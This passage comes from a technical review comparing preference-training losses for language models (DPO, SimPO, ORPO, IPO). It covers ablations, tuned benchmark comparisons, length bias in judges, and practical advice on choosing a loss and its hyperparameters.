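Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. They trained Zephyr's supervised Mistral-7B on the same pairs with the same loss, and changed only the score that the loss gives each answer. DPO's score is beta times the log-ratio between policy and reference. One alternative uses the policy's bare log-probability, $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The other keeps a reference that never sees the prompt:

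$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the probability the supervised model gives the answer without the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this score measures how well the answer predicts the prompt. The table gives the results at the best beta for each score.

| Score in the loss | Best beta | Length-controlled win rate | Ranking accuracy | Answer length (tokens) |
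|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| Bare log-probability | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

DPO leads the bare log-probability by just under two standard errors and the prompt-free reference by about one and a half. The difference in length is much harder to attribute to chance.

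The gradient weights may explain the extra length. Without a reference, a pair's initial weight depends on the policy margin, which mostly reflects length. At a beta of 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, with a margin of −120, starts with a weight of 0.77. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter and the margin is +120, the weight is 0.23. DPO starts both pairs at 0.50. At a beta of 100, the weights without a reference are practically 1 and 0, so training consists almost entirely of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. A prompt-free language model also assigns low probability to long answers, so subtracting its margin removes most of this effect.

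SimPO removes it by averaging over tokens, which this experiment didn't test. The result shows that deleting the reference margin from DPO is a mistake, but not whether SimPO is better or worse than DPO.

Liu and colleagues cite a published ORPO score of 14.7 on the same benchmark. That beats DPO at a beta of 0.1, where Zephyr's released model scored 13.42 and their own run scored 14.03, but not DPO at 0.01. Each of these gaps is less than one standard error, and they retuned only DPO, so the ranking could easily change again. Still, ORPO's lead over Zephyr's released model was smaller than DPO's gain from a better beta.

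### Why dropping the reference rewards entropy

Liu and colleagues also prove what the bare log-probability loss optimises. It is the objective from the previous section that rewards entropy, $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, in place of closeness to a reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta H(\pi)$$

The optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the substitution that turns DPO's optimum into its loss turns this one into the bare log-probability loss.

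If there are $N$ possible answers, the entropy equals $\log N$ minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as using a reference that assigns equal probability to every answer, so its margin is 0 on every pair. For the example pair, with a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.1, using this uniform reference raises the optimal margin from +6 to +10.

The best beta of 100 looks odd for such an objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that higher entropy helped to prevent degeneration, but at that beta the exact optimum is almost uniform over all possible strings, so a model that reached it would produce random text. More likely, a very high beta stops the push on each pair once the policy ranks it correctly, which limits degeneration.

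Many runs over-optimised in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments with freshly sampled summaries, but their controls show that the entropy bonus wasn't what kept the other runs stable. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia improved on its supervised checkpoint and did about as well without the bonus. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during runs that over-optimised.

Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it prevented the collapse of the 1B model at 10⁻⁶, but no penalty strength tested gave the 2.8B model a stable improvement. Limiting the size of each policy update didn't rescue the 2.8B model either. The safe distance from the supervised checkpoint also varied between models. The 1B and 6.9B models tolerated a KL divergence at which the 2.8B model had already over-optimised badly.

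These runs are weaker evidence about SimPO on fixed pairs, because a short run at a low learning rate never gets near the optimum of the entropy objective in that setting.

### ORPO with a supervised stage of its own

The most thorough attempt to put these losses on equal terms comes from the group behind TR-DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, begin by rewriting ORPO's penalty. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the typical token probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, it equals

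$$-\log p_w \;-\; \log(1-p_l) \;+\; \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

The first term is the supervised loss on the chosen answer, which ORPO adds a second time. For the example pair, the three terms are 1.20, 0.27 and −0.93, which sum to the 0.54 found earlier.

They infer that the separate supervised term may be redundant. The algebra alone doesn't establish this, because the last term offsets part of the first. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls to −2.00 per token and the rejected answer's falls to −3.00, the penalty drops from 0.54 to 0.29 even though the chosen answer has become much less probable.

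Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, using the chosen answers for any supervised stage and the pairs for preference training.

| Starting model and loss | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pretrained model, full ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Supervised checkpoint, full ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Supervised checkpoint, ORPO penalty alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
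| Supervised checkpoint, DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving the supervised term into its own stage raised ORPO's win rate by 9 points and brought it level with DPO. Adding a supervised stage while keeping the term in the loss did not help. Full ORPO may have been under-tuned, since its best learning rate was the highest one tried from both starting models, and its best lambda, 1.0, was also the highest tried. But better tuning would have to bring a large improvement to close the 9-point gap.

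Next, they multiplied the log odds ratio inside the penalty by a beta, as DPO does with its relative margin. Tuning this beta added another 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8B model, and 7 points on summaries of Reddit posts for a 3B model. It is different from lambda, the weight of the penalty, though some training code calls lambda "beta".

### The difference that remained after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues then compared eight losses, starting from the same supervised checkpoints and trying at least six betas and usually three or four learning rates for each loss. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0 with DPO, 19.1 with IPO, 20.9 with the ORPO penalty and 21.5 with SimPO, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The other four losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3.

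The four stronger losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and the ORPO penalty, are "pairwise", meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The four weaker losses are "pointwise" and push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap on every metric at this size. Using a reference doesn't separate the groups, since three of the four weaker losses use one.

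Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. The gap was unclear for a 3B model on the same data, and it mostly disappeared on the easier summarisation task, where all but one of the losses produced models that won at least 90% of comparisons.

They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, where software can check the answers, so no judge model is needed. The 14B model averaged 24.0 over six tests after supervised training, 32.8 with either DPO or ORPO, 32.3 with IPO and 31.5 with SimPO. The four pointwise losses scored about 31. At 7B, SimPO also trailed DPO by 1.3 points, but its best beta, 20, was the highest in the search, so a higher value might have scored better.

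The paper's claim that no tuned loss does better than DPO is slightly too strong, since SimPO leads by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard. But the pairwise losses, which include all the candidates in this section, differ only slightly in performance.

One reason for the similarity is that DPO tuned for chat hardly uses its reference. Its best beta for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, at which a reference margin of −40 changes a pair's initial weight by 0.03. On mathematics, the best values were 0.1 and 0.05, so the reference had much more influence. That might explain why SimPO, which has no reference, fell behind there, but ORPO also has none and matched DPO at 14B.

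The last experiment varied the amount of supervised data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 dialogues. With about 10% of the dialogues, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With only 1% to 5%, the two pairwise losses that use a reference, DPO and IPO, did best. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured this only on AlpacaEval 2, with settings they had tuned on the full-data checkpoint, so mathematics or coding may need more data. For chat, though, some 20,000 dialogues provide most of the benefit of a supervised stage, which weakens the main argument for one-stage ORPO.

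### Comparisons that SimPO still wins

Several groups have tuned both DPO and SimPO and still found SimPO ahead. The table's first four rows come from Yuan and colleagues, who used SimPO as a baseline for HyPO, and the last four from Pan and colleagues, who used it in their work on Pre-DPO. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the Arena-Hard score.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
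|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 22.6 / 7.9 | 27.3 / 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 24.3 / 23.0 | 30.7 / 30.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 10.5 / 10.6 | 13.1 / 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 / 30.6 | 33.8 / 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 24.8 / 33.1 | 34.7 / 38.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 / 62.9 | 51.7 / 62.4 |

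Yuan and colleagues tried only two learning rates and two betas for each method (0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, 2 and 10 for SimPO). Pan and colleagues first tried seven betas for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, and twelve combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO. They then tried four learning rates with each method's two best settings.

SimPO won from all four supervised checkpoints, by 2.6 to 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The two groups disagree on whether it also wins from the Instruct models. Pan and colleagues point to the difference in length between the two answers in each pair. This difference averages 47% of the longer answer's length in the original UltraFeedback pairs, but only 30% in the pairs they generated with Llama Instruct and 22% in those from Qwen Instruct, so length normalisation has less to correct. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that DPO with length normalisation matched SimPO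 from a supervised Mistral. But length can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO's developers also regenerated the pairs for their Instruct models and still found SimPO ahead.

DPO might also have done better with a lower beta. Its best beta for both of Pan and colleagues' supervised models was 0.005, the lowest they tried, and Yuan and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results at 0.003, which is lower than either group tried. Even so, DPO trailed by 10 points on the supervised Qwen model, and a slightly lower beta seems unlikely to make up that difference.

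Geng and colleagues got the opposite result starting from a strong supervised checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They tried 32 settings for SimPO, combining two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four pairs of beta and gamma. The best SimPO model averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, against 63.4 for DPO. Most of that gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1. On the other ten benchmarks, the averages differ by 0.3 points.

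Results on mathematics conflict as well. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that SimPO beat DPO even after trying twelve combinations of learning rate and beta for DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over five seeds, was 49.8% with DPO, 53.9% with ORPO and 38.2% with SimPO. Of the 19 alternatives to DPO in that study, only SimPO differed significantly from it after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit resembles the forgetting it causes at high learning rates, so it may be due more to the settings than to the loss.

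### How the set-up can decide the winner

Tuning two losses over the same hyperparameter values can still favour one of them. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tried betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 for both DPO and SimPO. That range suits DPO but contains none of SimPO's usual values, which run from 2 to 10.

Trying more settings also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. SimPO's developers had 48 settings available for SimPO and 12 for DPO in their search. If every setting were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.3 points, SimPO's best score would look about 0.8 points better than DPO's on average. That is too little to explain leads of 4 to 6 points, but a DPO search that missed the best region of settings could explain them, as the gap between different laboratories' DPO scores on Llama 3 8B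 suggests.

Comparing ORPO from a pretrained model with DPO from a supervised one tests whole pipelines, not just losses, and in Gorbatovski and colleagues' table the pipeline affected results far more than the loss did. Starting both losses from the same checkpoint removes that problem, but one checkpoint isn't enough to choose between them, because the ranking of DPO and SimPO changed between supervised and Instruct models in Pan and colleagues' results. Training each loss from at least two checkpoints shows whether the ranking depends on the checkpoint.

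Then there is the judge's taste for long answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports both versions of the AlpacaEval 2 score for the same models:

| Model | Method | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 39.5 | 41.8 | 1,909 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 37.7 | 44.0 | 1,763 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | DPO | 70.4 | 66.9 | 1,900 |
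| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | SimPO | 66.1 | 73.1 | 1,754 |

DPO wins on the plain score and SimPO on the length-corrected one, although DPO's answers are only about 8% longer. The correction is sensible if the extra text is padding, but it penalises DPO unfairly if users want the extra detail. Changing the benchmark can also reverse the ranking. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 1.2 on Arena-Hard. A developer should therefore choose the metric before seeing the results and read enough answers to know whether the longer ones are better.

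### What released models use

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method of preference training and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. Most open models with detailed recipes use DPO, but some have borrowed from SimPO. *AlphaPO* (2025) notes that SimPO's length normalisation inspired a change to Tülu's preference training. Geng and colleagues report that SimPO performed slightly worse than DPO in the Tülu 3 team's own comparison. So the team had evidence for keeping the reference model while averaging over tokens.

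Olmo 3's developers seem to have made the same choice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the DPO settings for the 7B Olmo 3 model as one epoch, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 5. In ordinary DPO, a beta of 5 would remove most of the gradient once the relative margin reached 0.4, so the loss is almost certainly the length-normalised version. For a 400-token answer, a beta of 5 applied to the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0125 applied to the total. That is close to the 0.01 that worked best for ordinary DPO in the Qwen3 study, which used Olmo 3's data.

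These choices are only modest evidence, because a team with a working recipe has little reason to replace it.

### Choosing by circumstance

Length-normalised DPO is the best loss to try first when training a supervised checkpoint on downloaded pairs whose answers differ a lot in length. It achieved nearly all of SimPO's advantage in the one direct test, and it keeps a reference model. Ordinary DPO is the better default for an Instruct model trained on its own answers, because length normalisation lowered the score in that setting.

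Memory is rarely a reason to choose SimPO over DPO, because DPO can store the reference model's log-probabilities before training. SimPO has the advantage when that isn't possible, for example when the data arrive as a stream and a second copy of the model doesn't fit in memory.

A developer with only a pretrained model should fine-tune it on about 20,000 good dialogues and then run DPO. One-stage ORPO makes sense when there is time for only one training run and a lower chat score is acceptable. If the supervised checkpoint was fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples, the evidence favours DPO over SimPO.

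A small tuning budget also favours DPO, which has two main settings to SimPO's three. SimPO is also sensitive to its beta. *$\xi$-DPO* points out that a pair whose chosen answer leads by 0.5 per token still contributes to training at a beta of 5 but hardly at all at 10. With fewer than about ten runs, it is better to use them all on DPO than to tune both methods badly. With twenty or more, each loss should get the same number of runs, with beta ranging from roughly 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO and 2 to 10 for SimPO.

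If the model has to keep its other abilities, or will generate new pairs for later rounds, the reference is worth keeping at a beta of 0.05 or more. At 0.003 it offers little protection. DPO can also seriously damage those abilities. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO averaged 24.3 over six knowledge and reasoning tests, scoring near chance on two, while the SimPO model averaged 36.4. The paper's correction to the loss raised DPO's average to 36.4. With either loss, such tests belong in the hyperparameter search from the first run, alongside the chat benchmark.
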